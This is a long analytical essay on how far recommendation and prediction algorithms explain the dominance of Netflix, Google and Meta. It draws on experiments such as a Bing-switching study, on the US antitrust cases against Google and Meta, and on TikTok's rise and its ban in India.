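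Nearly everything known about Netflix's system comes from people it paid. Everyone who wrote the paper on the 60-day experiment worked there at the time. Of the six people who wrote the simulation paper, five were employees with a financial stake in the company. The sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor who also worked on the study of Apple's prompt and online shops. Netflix has an interest in showing that its algorithms are valuable, and outsiders can't check the data. But an effect of 0.21% does little to promote those algorithms, and a randomised experiment on millions of people leaves less room for choices that favour Netflix than a simulation does.

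### Whether better predictions are running out of value

The 60-day experiment suggests that more accuracy is still valuable, even though the contest and the table of simulated systems both look like clear cases of diminishing returns. In the table, matrix factorisation gets within 4% of today's system.

A 4% loss is equivalent to a 4.2% gain since matrix factorisation. Spread evenly over the ten years since 2015, that would be 0.07% every two months. The experiment found a gain three times as large, so on these figures progress has sped up. At 0.21% every two months, the gain over ten years would be about 13%.

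The two figures aren't strictly comparable, however, even though both studies counted days with a play. The 4% comes from a simulation against an untuned algorithm, and the 0.21% from an experiment against the system Netflix was using. We also don't know whether such gains accumulate. Some updates may replace earlier ones, and others may only stop the system from getting worse as the catalogue and people's tastes change. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt warn that existing members often respond well to a new algorithm at first just because it brings up titles they hadn't noticed. The effect in the 60-day experiment was steady or growing from week to week, which is evidence against a quick fade. But two months is short, and a different two months might have gone better or worse.

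Returns also depend on what the improvements cost, which neither study reports. If Netflix gained as much in 2025 as in 2015 but needed five times as many engineers and computers, it gained less per dollar spent. Meta's gains follow this pattern, since each one requires doubling the computing power.

More data also brings diminishing returns. When Zielnicki and colleagues trained their model on 1% of the 2 million members, its ability to explain the experiment's results fell by almost 60%. But about 600,000 members were enough for the model to beat a version that relied on descriptions of the titles, such as staff tags, cast and genre, and adding more members helped less and less.

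The contest produced diminishing returns while its data and objective stayed the same. Netflix then changed both by moving from star ratings to viewing records, and the later gains came from that change. A company that seems to have exhausted useful gains in accuracy may have done so only on the measure it is using.

### Why a feed may depend on prediction more

Netflix's 7,000 titles are all professional productions that it chose to make or license, so even a random selection contains something watchable, and a list of hits contains plenty. A feed chooses from millions of posts, most of them by amateurs and many in a language the user can't read. Random choice would make an app like TikTok, which mostly shows videos by strangers, close to useless, so the loss there would probably be far larger than Netflix's 16%. A popularity list also helps less when posts are a few hours old and have little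 viewing history.

A feed also learns faster. A Netflix member may make one choice in an evening and then watch for two hours, while someone watching 20-second videos for two hours gives the system 360 reactions to learn from.

Revenue depends more directly on viewing time in an ad-funded feed than in a subscription service. A subscriber pays the same fee whether she watches 50 hours a month or 51, so the service earns more from the extra hour only if it persuades her to stay or to recommend the service to a friend. A feed can show more ads when people spend more time on it. If Meta's advertising revenue rose in proportion to time spent, a 0.37% increase in time spent would be worth about $230 million a quarter. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because more ad space tends to lower the price of each ad.

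Because Netflix pays for what it shows, it can profit from better predictions in a way that Meta mostly can't. By Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's measure, ranking titles for each person spread viewing over about four times as many titles as ranking them by popularity. A company that can find the audience for a modest drama can rely less on expensive hits. Meta gets most Instagram posts for free, so finding viewers for an obscure post saves it little, though doing so may keep those viewers scrolling.

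## Why Google dominates search

A person who searches for "waterproof running shoes" has told the search engine what she wants, so Google has less to guess than Netflix or Instagram does, yet it handles about 90% of the world's web searches. Its ad auctions explain how it makes money from those searches, but not why so many people use Google to search.

Google attributes its lead to better results. Antitrust authorities point to two other advantages. Google has far more data on what searchers click, and it pays companies such as Apple and Samsung to make it the default on their devices. People may also stay with Google out of habit, or because they underestimate rivals they have never tried. Of these explanations, only better results and more data involve prediction, and results can be better for reasons other than machine learning.

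### PageRank and the early lead

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, developed PageRank at Stanford University in the late 1990s. Other search engines relied heavily on matching the words in a query to the words on a page, which made it easy to move a page up the results by repeating popular words. PageRank instead scores a page by the links that point to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score. The score of page i is

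PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j),

where N is the number of pages, the sum covers every page j that links to i, L(j) is the number of links on page j, and d is usually set at 0.85.

Suppose the web had only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The scores are 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores higher because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links to nothing else, while B's link comes from A, which divides its vote between B and C.

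This calculation involves no training and no data on searchers. It uses the judgements people made when they chose which pages to link to. Google did learn from users' behaviour fairly early in other parts of the service, including its ads. But it already had 47% of American searches by the end of 2006, and it didn't announce RankBrain, its first widely known machine-learning system for ranking results, until 2015. Machine learning therefore probably had little to do with Google's early lead. PageRank can't explain why Google is still ahead, though, since rivals have had more than 20 years to analyse links too.

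### What clicks add to the ranking

Rivals can't easily copy Google's records of what people do with search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a court's description of these "click-and-query" data, which pair each query with the user's response. They include which link the user clicked, how long she hovered over it, and whether and how quickly she came back from the page. If most people who search for "jaguar speed" skip a page about cars, click the third result and don't come back, the search engine has good reason to move the third result up.

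This could create a loop in which more users produce more data, more data improve the results, and better results attract more users. Hovenkamp (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, describes the process as resembling a network effect, although it doesn't require anyone's friends to use the same search engine. Suppose that each extra percentage point of market share eventually brings another k points through better results. Those k points bring k² more, and so on, so the total gain is

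1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

If k is 0.01, the loop adds only 1% to any initial advantage. If k is 0.5, the loop doubles the advantage, and if k reaches 1, one company takes the whole market.

Estimating k requires knowing how much data improves search results and how many users those improvements attract. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. To estimate the effect of data, they followed 43,991 search terms new to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for up to a year each. They measured how often users clicked the top result as Bing gathered more searches for the same term. Clicks can also change because different people start searching for a term, for example once a news story gets old, so Allcott and colleagues counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different page at the top.

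They found that results improve with the number of searches, and each doubling adds about half a percentage point to the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. With Google's data, Bing's overall rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or one extra click on the top result for every 77 searches.

Earlier studies found gains of a similar size. Allcott and colleagues cite He and others (2017), who found that increasing the number of searches for a term from 300 to 1,900 raised the click rate by about 2 percentage points. The formula from Allcott and colleagues gives 1.5 points. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a rise of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, where the formula gives 6.1.

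More data are still useful despite diminishing returns, because many searches are rare. More than 38.7% of searches on Bing were for terms entered fewer than 100 times in a year, and even Bing has few clicks to learn from for those. The logarithm also implies that data matter more to a newcomer than to Bing. A start-up with a thousandth of Google's data is ten doublings behind, and at half a percentage point per doubling, that is a gap of about five points. This is a rough extrapolation, and the estimate depends on new search terms being similar to old ones. It also leaves out other advantages of size, such as having the money for a larger index of the web.

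### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in spring 2024 to find out why people choose Google. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches on a desktop or laptop. Of the 1,461 people in the final sample, 96% normally used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

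| Group | Bing's share of searches during the payment | Bing's share in the later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Control: irrelevant instructions about bookmarks | – | 1% |
| Active choice: must say which default they want, then gets help setting it | – | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus: an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then an active choice | 60% | 22% |
| Default change: an offer of $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then no reminder | 73% | 40% |

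Making people choose a search engine had almost no effect. It raised Bing's share, averaged over the following weeks, from 0.7% to 1.9%. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that 1.1% of Google users switched when they had to choose, a figure later revised to 1.2%. If people stayed with Google only because changing a setting is a nuisance, many more would have left once someone walked them through it.

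But most of the people who had to choose hadn't used Bing. Of the people who took the money and used Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it. In a survey at the end, 66% of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Two weeks of use also closed more than a third of the gap between their ratings of Google and Bing. Bing users who tried Google didn't change their minds in the same way, probably because nearly everyone already knows what Google is like.

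Nobody asked the default-change group to choose again after the two days. Bing's share in that group fell slowly, then settled at 40%, compared with 22% in the group that had to make a second choice. Some of these users had come to prefer Bing, but 42% of those who stayed with it and answered the survey said that they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to their default.

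Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks got it 31% of searches, and offering $25 got it 74%. Many people hardly care which search engine they use, but a sizeable minority would give up $25 to avoid Bing for that long. The sample may understate how much money it takes to get people to switch, since small payments are likely to matter more to people who take surveys for money.

One part of the experiment comes close to testing what happens when a firm's predictions get worse and everything else stays the same. For some people who were trying Bing, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and users rated Bing's links as less relevant. Yet the reversal lowered Bing's later market share by only 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes both no effect and a loss of 9 points. More than a third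 of users stayed with Bing when the order was normal, so the estimate amounts to losing about one in ten of them, or about one in four at the high end of the margin of error.

That is a surprisingly small loss, but users could still find the useful links by scrolling down the page. A search engine that failed to find those links at all would presumably lose many more people.

### What Google would keep without these advantages

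Allcott and colleagues used the results to simulate the American desktop market, treating it as a contest between Google and Bing.

| Scenario | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Everyone pays attention and chooses, with today's beliefs | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| Everyone knows how good both are, but many still don't pay attention | 79.7% | 20.3% |
| Everyone knows how good both are and chooses | 75.8% | 24.2% |
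| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then everyone on Chrome chooses | 74.1% | 25.9% |

Removing inattention, the effort of switching and mistaken beliefs would more than double Bing's share, to 24%, but Google would still have 76% of the market. Google's lead would shrink from 78 percentage points to 52, so these frictions account for about a third of it.

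If people paid attention to their choice of search engine but learned nothing new about the options, Google would gain slightly. Some people on Chrome, Google's browser, would switch to Bing, but a few more people on Microsoft's Edge, where Bing is the default, would switch to Google. Correcting people's beliefs about the search engines would by itself lower Google's share by 9 points, and making both changes would lower it by 13. The combined effect is larger because most people now have two reasons to use Google: it is their default, and they would choose it anyway.

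Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default everywhere would reduce Google's market share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user $73 a year worse off, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get round to switching back. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would avoid nearly all of that harm and still reduce Google's share by 15 points.

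Allcott and colleagues estimate that if Google shared its click data with Bing, Google's share would stay at 88.9%. Bing's results would improve a little, but few people would switch because of it. Even if everyone also knew how good Bing was and chose freely, sharing the data would itself lower Google's share by less than half a percentage point. The loop between users and data adds only about 1% to the effect of the other changes, so k is about 0.01. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, but the effect stayed small when they assumed that users respond to better results as strongly as their experiment allows.

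The researchers, who work at Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, have ties to both Google and Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff previously worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. The Sloan Foundation, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania funded the study. Microsoft might like the finding that people underrate Bing, but the finding that Google's data would hardly help Bing is awkward for any rival that wants access to that data.

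### Phones

The experiment covered only computers, and switching may be harder on a phone, where the evidence is thinner. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that competes with Google on privacy, tested a menu of search engines on 12,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. According to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020), DuckDuckGo concluded that such a menu could cut Google's share of mobile searches by 20% in the United States, 22% in Britain and 16% in Australia. Moving Google to the last screen of the menu made no significant difference, which suggests that people were looking for Google.

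DuckDuckGo stood to gain from a large number, and people may not go on to use what they pick in a test. When the European Union had Google show Android users a choice screen, the effect on market shares was small, according to research that Allcott and colleagues cite. The UK government's *User choice conduct requirement* proposes a stronger version, in which the screen appears when people first use a device or browser and returns at regular intervals. Repeating the screen would reach people who had stopped paying attention, but it wouldn't by itself give them experience of another search engine.

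Kandula, Cohney and Mayer describe a better test in *Competition by Design*, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Their experiment has 15 conditions on computers and iPhones. Some iPhone users choose from a list of five search engines, some see the same list with Google last or missing, and others have DuckDuckGo set as their default automatically. The researchers later check whether the changes have lasted. They were still collecting data in September 2025, so the experiment can't yet show whether defaults matter more on phones than on computers.

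Choice screens might also have a drawback that experiments lasting a few weeks would miss. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* argues that they help users in the short run but deprive the weaker search engine of searches it needs to learn from. How much this matters depends on how quickly data improve results. If the estimates from Bing are right, a search engine of Bing's size would lose little, while a much smaller one would lose more.

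### United States v. Google

The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He accepted that Google had the best search engine, but found that its contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers had shut rivals out of the most efficient ways of reaching users. The contracts kept them from getting enough queries and data to compete, and discouraged others from investing in search.

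Google was spending $26 billion a year on default positions, although people in an experiment chose Google anyway. It had to consider who would get the default if it stopped paying. In the simulation, making Bing the default on every browser would cut Google's share from 89% to 50%, so it would be worth paying a lot to prevent that even if most users prefer Google. Companies that buy ads on searches for their own names are in a similar position when a competitor would otherwise take the top place.

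The payments also create a loop. More searches bring in more advertising revenue, which pays for more defaults, which bring in more searches, even if Google's results don't improve. Ad prediction helps fund the payments by raising what Google earns from each search. If Google earns more per search than its rivals do, it can bid more for a default.

Allcott and colleagues also cite the court's finding, based on Google's internal experiments, that Google could make its results considerably worse without losing much revenue. This is consistent with the weak response to Bing's reversed results. But it may partly result from Google's dominance. Users who have never tried another search engine may put up with a worse one because they don't expect to find anything better.

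Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia banned exclusive contracts and barred Google from making payments conditional on keeping its products in place for more than a year. But the court let Google keep paying for defaults, because a ban would substantially harm the companies that receive the money. Google didn't have to sell its Chrome browser or offer choice screens, which the court said nobody had shown to improve competition. It had to share some of its search index and click data with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results and ads while they built their own systems.

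The ruling fits the experiment well on choice screens, but it assumes that data has a stronger effect than the Bing estimates suggest. However, the remedy would also give rivals index data and ready-made results, which the simulation didn't cover and which would help a new company much more than Bing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that the ruling leaves in place the payments at the centre of the case. If users' lack of experience with rivals protects Google, that is a serious gap, because giving rivals data doesn't lead anyone to try them.

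No witness at the original trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but by 2025 tens of millions of people were asking them questions they would once have typed into Google. The court therefore extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's chatbot, Gemini. It thought chatbots might still change the market, but noted that no rival had yet taken market share from Google.

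The remedies had made slow progress by the end of 2026. At a hearing in October, Mehta complained about how long it was taking to prepare the sharing of data and search results (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn both the finding of monopoly and the remedies, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*). The government and the states want to keep the finding but stop Google's payments to be the default. The states warn that Google could otherwise buy future defaults with the proceeds of its past conduct (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court has scheduled oral arguments in this case and the government's case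 against Meta for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

A separate case concerns the software that places ads on other companies' websites. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the servers publishers use to manage their ad space and the exchanges where they sell it. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that the main violation was tying the two products together, and that Google had acquired both. In September 2026, Brinkema declined to make Google sell its exchange, but ordered it to end the tie and let rival ad servers receive the exchange's bids on equal terms for six years. Google charges publishers a 20% fee on the exchange, and the government's own expert estimated that removing just one of its pricing rules would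 lower the fee to about 16.6%, in line with rivals. The extra 3.4 points came from Google's control over how publishers could sell, rather than from predicting clicks. Google plans to appeal, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

### How much each explanation can carry

On American computers, inattention and mistaken beliefs account for about a third of Google's lead over Bing. Defaults sustain both, mainly by keeping most people from ever trying another search engine. The effort of changing a setting hardly matters. The true share could well be higher. Allcott and colleagues had people use Bing for two weeks, which may be too short to get used to it after many years with Google. They found that exposure to Bing would have larger effects if people were still learning about it when the two weeks ended. Defaults may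 also be more powerful on phones.

Click data explain very little of why Google stays ahead of Bing, which already has enough searches to learn most of what it can from clicks. A lack of click data could be a much bigger obstacle for a new company, and the court may be right that contracts that deprived rivals of data also discouraged them from entering the market. Nobody has measured how many competitors would exist without those contracts.

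The remaining two-thirds of the lead reflects a preference for Google among people who know both search engines. Better prediction could explain at most this share, and probably explains much less, because people also like other things about Google, from the size of its index to the look of the page. When the experiment made Bing's ranking much worse, most of the people who would otherwise have stayed with Bing still did.

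## Why Meta grew, and how TikTok broke in

Unlike a search engine, a social network becomes much more useful to people when their friends join. Facebook's early growth probably came more from this effect than from any prediction. TikTok later attracted more than 170 million Americans, who didn't need any friends on the app to use it.

### Friends before algorithms

Facebook opened to Harvard students in 2004, spread to other colleges and admitted the general public in 2006. By the end of 2011, almost 850 million people were using it each month, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in the antitrust case *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

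Starting with colleges was a good idea for Facebook because a user cares much more about how many of her friends have joined than about the total. Suppose a new network has 1,000 members. If they all attend one college of 2,000 students, a member can expect to find half her college friends there. If they are scattered among 10 million students, she can expect to find only one in 10,000 of them. This may be how Facebook overtook MySpace, which was much larger in 2006.

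Facebook's feed ranked posts, but crudely by today's standards. In 2010 its engineers described a formula called EdgeRank, which multiplied scores for the viewer's closeness to the poster, the type of post, and how recent the post was. The candidates were mostly posts by friends, so even a poor ranking showed people something about someone they knew. Facebook also used prediction to suggest people a user might know, which helped by making the network denser.

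The main evidence for the network effect is that Facebook's growth came before modern machine learning. Nobody ran an experiment that could separate the influence of friends from that of Facebook's design or luck.

### What Zuckerberg thought he was buying

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, for $1 billion and $19 billion according to Shopifreaks' *FTC asks D.C. Circuit appeals court to revive its monopoly case* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American antitrust law, allowed both purchases.

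In February 2012 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, emailed his finance chief to explain why he was interested in buying companies like Instagram. A committee of the House of Representatives published the emails in 2020. Zuckerberg wrote that social products have network effects and that there are only so many social features to invent. Once a company has won with one of them, he argued, others find it hard to displace it without doing something different. He wrote that Facebook would really be buying time, because it would have a year or more to build the same features into its own products before another newcomer reached a similar size. In a follow-up less than an hour later, he denied that he meant to buy companies to stop them competing.

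The emails are evidence of what Zuckerberg believed, and he may have been wrong. But he had better information than anyone, and he worried about losing to a rival network rather than a rival algorithm. Instagram was then a photo editor with a feed of pictures from accounts the user followed, so Facebook wasn't buying a superior recommender system.

No one knows how much the purchases added to Meta's power. Instagram might have become a strong competitor on its own, or it might have stayed much smaller without Facebook's money, engineers and advertisers.

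### A feed that works without friends

The Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok in the United States in 2018. TikTok picks videos for its main feed, the For You page, according to a viewer's interests, regardless of who made them. Users spend more than 70% of their time in the app on that page. TikTok has tried to become more social, with little success. One of its executives estimated that fewer than 10% of users import their contacts, and the tab for friends' videos gets about 1% of viewing time.

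Short videos give such a system a lot to learn from, because viewers show whether they are interested without tapping anything, for example by watching a 15-second clip twice or swiping it away after two seconds. On a page of text and photos, someone who scrolls past a post may have read it or ignored it. TikTok said in 2020 that it treats watching a longer video to the end as a strong sign of interest.

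New videos are harder to recommend because nobody has reacted to them yet. By most accounts, TikTok shows each one to a small trial audience and widens the audience if those people respond well, though the company hasn't published the details. Suppose 30% of viewers finish a typical video, and the app tries a new one on 200 people. The measured rate would typically be off by √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or about 3 percentage points. A video that 45% of people finish would clearly stand out, but one that 33% finish would not.

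A trial like this takes 50 minutes of total viewing time for a 15-second video and almost 67 hours for a 20-minute programme. The format and the prediction therefore help each other, so it is difficult to credit TikTok's success to just one of them.

### How fast ByteDance's systems learn

*Monolith*, a paper by ByteDance engineers (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), describes one of the company's recommender systems. It starts from the problem that a person's interests can change within minutes, while an ordinary model keeps using what it learned when it was last trained.

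Monolith represents users and items with lists of numbers, as matrix factorisation does. Many systems save memory by letting some users or items share a list, which mixes up the tastes of people who have nothing in common. Monolith instead gives each its own list and saves memory by leaving out users and items that have appeared only a few times and deleting those that have been inactive for too long.

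It then learns continuously. When a user clicks or likes something, the software matches that action with the information the model had when it made the recommendation, and trains on the pair. About once a minute, it sends the changed lists to the computers that serve recommendations. The rest of the model, which holds more general patterns, changes slowly enough to need only one update a day.

Liu and colleagues tested the value of speed on a public dataset of one week of ad clicks. They trained a model on five days and had it predict clicks on the other two. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing would get 50%.

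| Updates during the last two days | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | about 79.4% |
| Every 5 hours | 79.66% |
| Every hour | 79.78% |
| Every 30 minutes | 79.80% |

Updating the model every five hours instead of never brought most of the gain, and updating it every half hour instead of every hour added almost nothing. A live test on one of ByteDance's own ad models showed a much larger gain, with AUC 14% to 18% higher on each of seven days. But Liu and colleagues don't report how out of date the comparison model was, and a very stale model would be easy to beat.

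This is good evidence that ByteDance was skilled at building recommender systems, but much weaker evidence about why TikTok grew. The product Liu and colleagues name is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses, and their live comparison of training methods covered ads, not videos. They published four years after TikTok reached the United States, and measured accuracy but not whether people stayed longer.

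### What else helped TikTok

TikTok got its first American users from Musical.ly, an app for short music videos that was popular with American teenagers. ByteDance agreed to buy Musical.ly in 2017, for a reported price of up to $1 billion, and merged it into TikTok in August 2018. ByteDance also spent close to $1 billion advertising TikTok in 2018, according to press reports, much of it on the services of its future rivals.

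The app also made videos easy to produce. Users could film a duet with someone else's clip or borrow its sound. Apptopia, a company that sells data on app use, noted that established local apps quickly added such features when India banned TikTok. Their makers evidently thought the tools mattered.

Advertising can explain why people download an app, but it doesn't explain well why they keep opening it. TikTok had 93 million monthly American users in September 2020 and more than 170 million by early 2025. Musical.ly already had short videos, music and a young audience, but it never threatened Facebook on this scale. Its merger with TikTok brought in ByteDance's recommender system, but also ByteDance's advertising budget and a new brand, so comparing the app before and after the merger can't isolate the recommender's effect.

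The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the share of Americans who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and that faster, cheaper mobile data had made it practical to watch video anywhere. Meanwhile, people's older friend networks had become less interesting. A person who joined Facebook at college might still be getting updates from people she hadn't spoken to in ten years. An email thread among Meta's executives included the line "A lot of people's friend graphs are stale". These connections had protected Facebook from competitors, and they were losing value without any rival having to copy them.

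By 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4% to 7%. Among Facebook users who had installed TikTok, the estimate was 17% to 26%. These figures imply that only about a quarter of Facebook's users had TikTok. The estimate for TikTok users may exaggerate the app's effect if people who were already tired of Facebook were more likely to install it.

### Meta becomes more like TikTok

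Meta responded with Reels, its own feed of short videos by strangers, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. By January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends, and only 7% of their time on Instagram. Most time on Instagram went to Reels, which was also the most-used part of Facebook.

The change was expensive. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, including the cost of training and running a large AI model. A company with $161 billion in annual advertising revenue could easily afford that, but few start-ups could. Meta could also show Reels to billions of existing users on the first day, while a new app would have had to buy advertising.

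People wanted more videos, but they had also started sending private messages to small groups instead of posting publicly, which left Meta with fewer posts from friends to show. One internal presentation warned that Instagram was running out of them. So the fall to 17% and 7% doesn't measure how much people preferred the algorithm's recommendations to friends' posts, because there were also fewer friends' posts in the feed.

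### FTC v. Meta

In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market that contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, and had kept that monopoly by buying rivals. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. On November 18, 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta.

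He relied largely on what people did when an app became costly or disappeared.

| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube fails for 90 minutes, 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| Meta's apps fail for several hours, October 2021 | TikTok gained the most use, then YouTube |
| TikTok goes offline in the US for about half a day, January 2025 | Time on Instagram rose 58% to 72%, and on Facebook 10% to 12% |
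| An experiment pays people to use Facebook or Instagram less | Time on the app fell by about two-thirds, and YouTube gained the most, then Meta's other app, then TikTok |

The economist John List, whom Meta hired as an expert, ran the payment experiment with 6,000 people, offering some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. A popular app would gain some of the freed time even if it were no substitute, so List divided each app's share of that time by its usual share of phone use. An app that normally had 5% of phone use and received 13.5% of the freed time would have a ratio of 2.7. That was TikTok's ratio among people paid to use Instagram less, compared with 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat.

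The FTC objected that such results can mislead. A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so even poor substitutes can look like close ones. Lawyers call this the Cellophane fallacy, after a case about the wrapping material. On a free app, the equivalent of a higher price is mainly more ads. Boasberg answered that when Facebook removed all ads for a small group of users, they spent only 7% more time on it, so excess advertising could not explain the losses to TikTok.

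The FTC also compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which starts selling pet food and then claims to compete with pet shops. The supermarket still has no competitor for groceries, and in the FTC's view Meta still had none for keeping up with friends. But users had been leaving for TikTok before Reels existed, when Facebook and Instagram had much more of their friends' content. When Meta gave Reels to some users and withheld it from others, those with Reels spent less time on their Instagram feed. This is fairly strong evidence that strangers' videos can replace friends' posts, at least as a way of passing the time.

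Nearly all of this evidence came from Meta, and the FTC offered no measurements of its own. *Drivers of Digital Attention* (Aridor, 2022) gives it some independent support. Aridor shut off Instagram or YouTube on people's phones and concluded from how they then spent their time that the relevant markets may be larger than regulators have assumed.

Another weakness of experiments like these is that one person leaves while her friends stay. For *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 900 young American TikTok users in January 2025, when a ban looked likely. They asked how much each participant would have to be paid to give up another app for four weeks in three situations: if TikTok stayed available, if the participant alone had to leave it, and if the government banned it for everyone. The table shows the percentage of people who valued the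 other app more without TikTok, minus the percentage who valued it less.

| App | If only the participant leaves TikTok | If everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 points | 48.1 points |
| YouTube | 24.4 points | 41.8 points |
| Snapchat | slightly below zero | 14.8 points |

People expected video creators and their own friends to move when TikTok closed, and this made the alternatives more attractive. So the court's experiment may well have understated how readily whole groups of people switch. The result also complicates the idea that TikTok owes nothing to a network effect. A viewer doesn't need friends on it, but she does need a large number of strangers making videos, and they want an audience. (Bursztyn is also the founder of NOMO, which supplied data for the study, and Gentzkow advises it.)

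With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of the time Americans spent on these apps. Without YouTube, the FTC's expert put Meta's share at 54%, and Boasberg noted that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a share below 75%. He ruled only on the present, because the law the FTC used lets it stop current or imminent violations but not punish past ones. He accepted that apps for keeping up with friends might have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. The ruling therefore leaves open whether Meta once had a monopoly and kept it through acquisitions.

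The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026, and its spokesperson said that Meta's market power had been "on full display" in 2020 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). In its opening brief in May, the FTC argued that the judge should have considered whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial. More than two dozen state attorneys general backed the FTC (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). In August, Meta defended the judge's focus on the present (Koenig, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*, 2026). The FTC again asked the court to reinstate the case in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027.

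### India without TikTok

India banned TikTok at the end of June 2020 and has not lifted the ban, so people there had time to settle on alternatives. List estimated the effect by comparing India with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries whose use of Meta's apps had followed the same pattern before the ban. Within two weeks, Indians were spending over 20% more time on Facebook, while time in the comparison group fell. After nine months, the increase in India was over 60%, with no change in the comparison group. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and about 25% in the comparison group, so the ban roughly doubled the time Indians spent there.

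This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but India is only one country. If anything else increased Indians' use of Meta's apps after June 2020, such as a local wave of the pandemic, the estimated effect of the ban would include that increase.

The increase in the first two weeks came too early for rival recommender systems to explain much of it. Facebook didn't get Reels until the following year. People turned first to apps they already had, regardless of what those apps offered. Downloads of Indian video apps such as Chingari and Roposo also rose sharply over the next month.

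American companies launched their own copies of TikTok. YouTube released a trial version of Shorts in India within months, and Instagram pushed out Reels in August. According to Time, the comedian Dushyant Kukreja got about as many views on Shorts as he had on TikTok, and his YouTube following grew from 40,000 to over 6 million. About a year after the ban, Instagram had benefited from it most, according to Apptopia. Four years after the ban, an observer interviewed by Marketplace thought that American companies had taken much more of the market than Indian ones.

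The Indian apps had a head start of weeks or months and a similar format, so being early with a copy of TikTok wasn't enough. Instagram and YouTube had large existing audiences, more money and probably better models, but we can't tell from India alone which of these advantages was decisive. Successful creators like Kukreja also aren't a representative group, since few journalists write about those who lost their following and gave up.

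Meta's figures show how much time its own apps gained in India after TikTok had gone, but not how much of people's old TikTok time went to something other than apps. We therefore can't rule out that much of it did, as we might expect if TikTok's predictions had been impossible to match. In the United States, where TikTok remained, its number of users grew by about 80% after September 2020, even though Instagram already had Reels. Rivals could evidently do well with a copy once TikTok had gone, but they couldn't win back most of its users while it was available. That might be because TikTok predicted better, or because its users and creators were already established on it.

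### When prediction mattered

Prediction explains little of Facebook's rise to 850 million users but much more of TikTok's rise, because a feed of strangers' videos depends on good selection. But ByteDance's money and its purchase of Musical.ly also gave TikTok a start that few companies could have afforded. Since 2020 Meta has come to depend on prediction too, because people could find almost the same thing on TikTok or YouTube if Reels became much worse.

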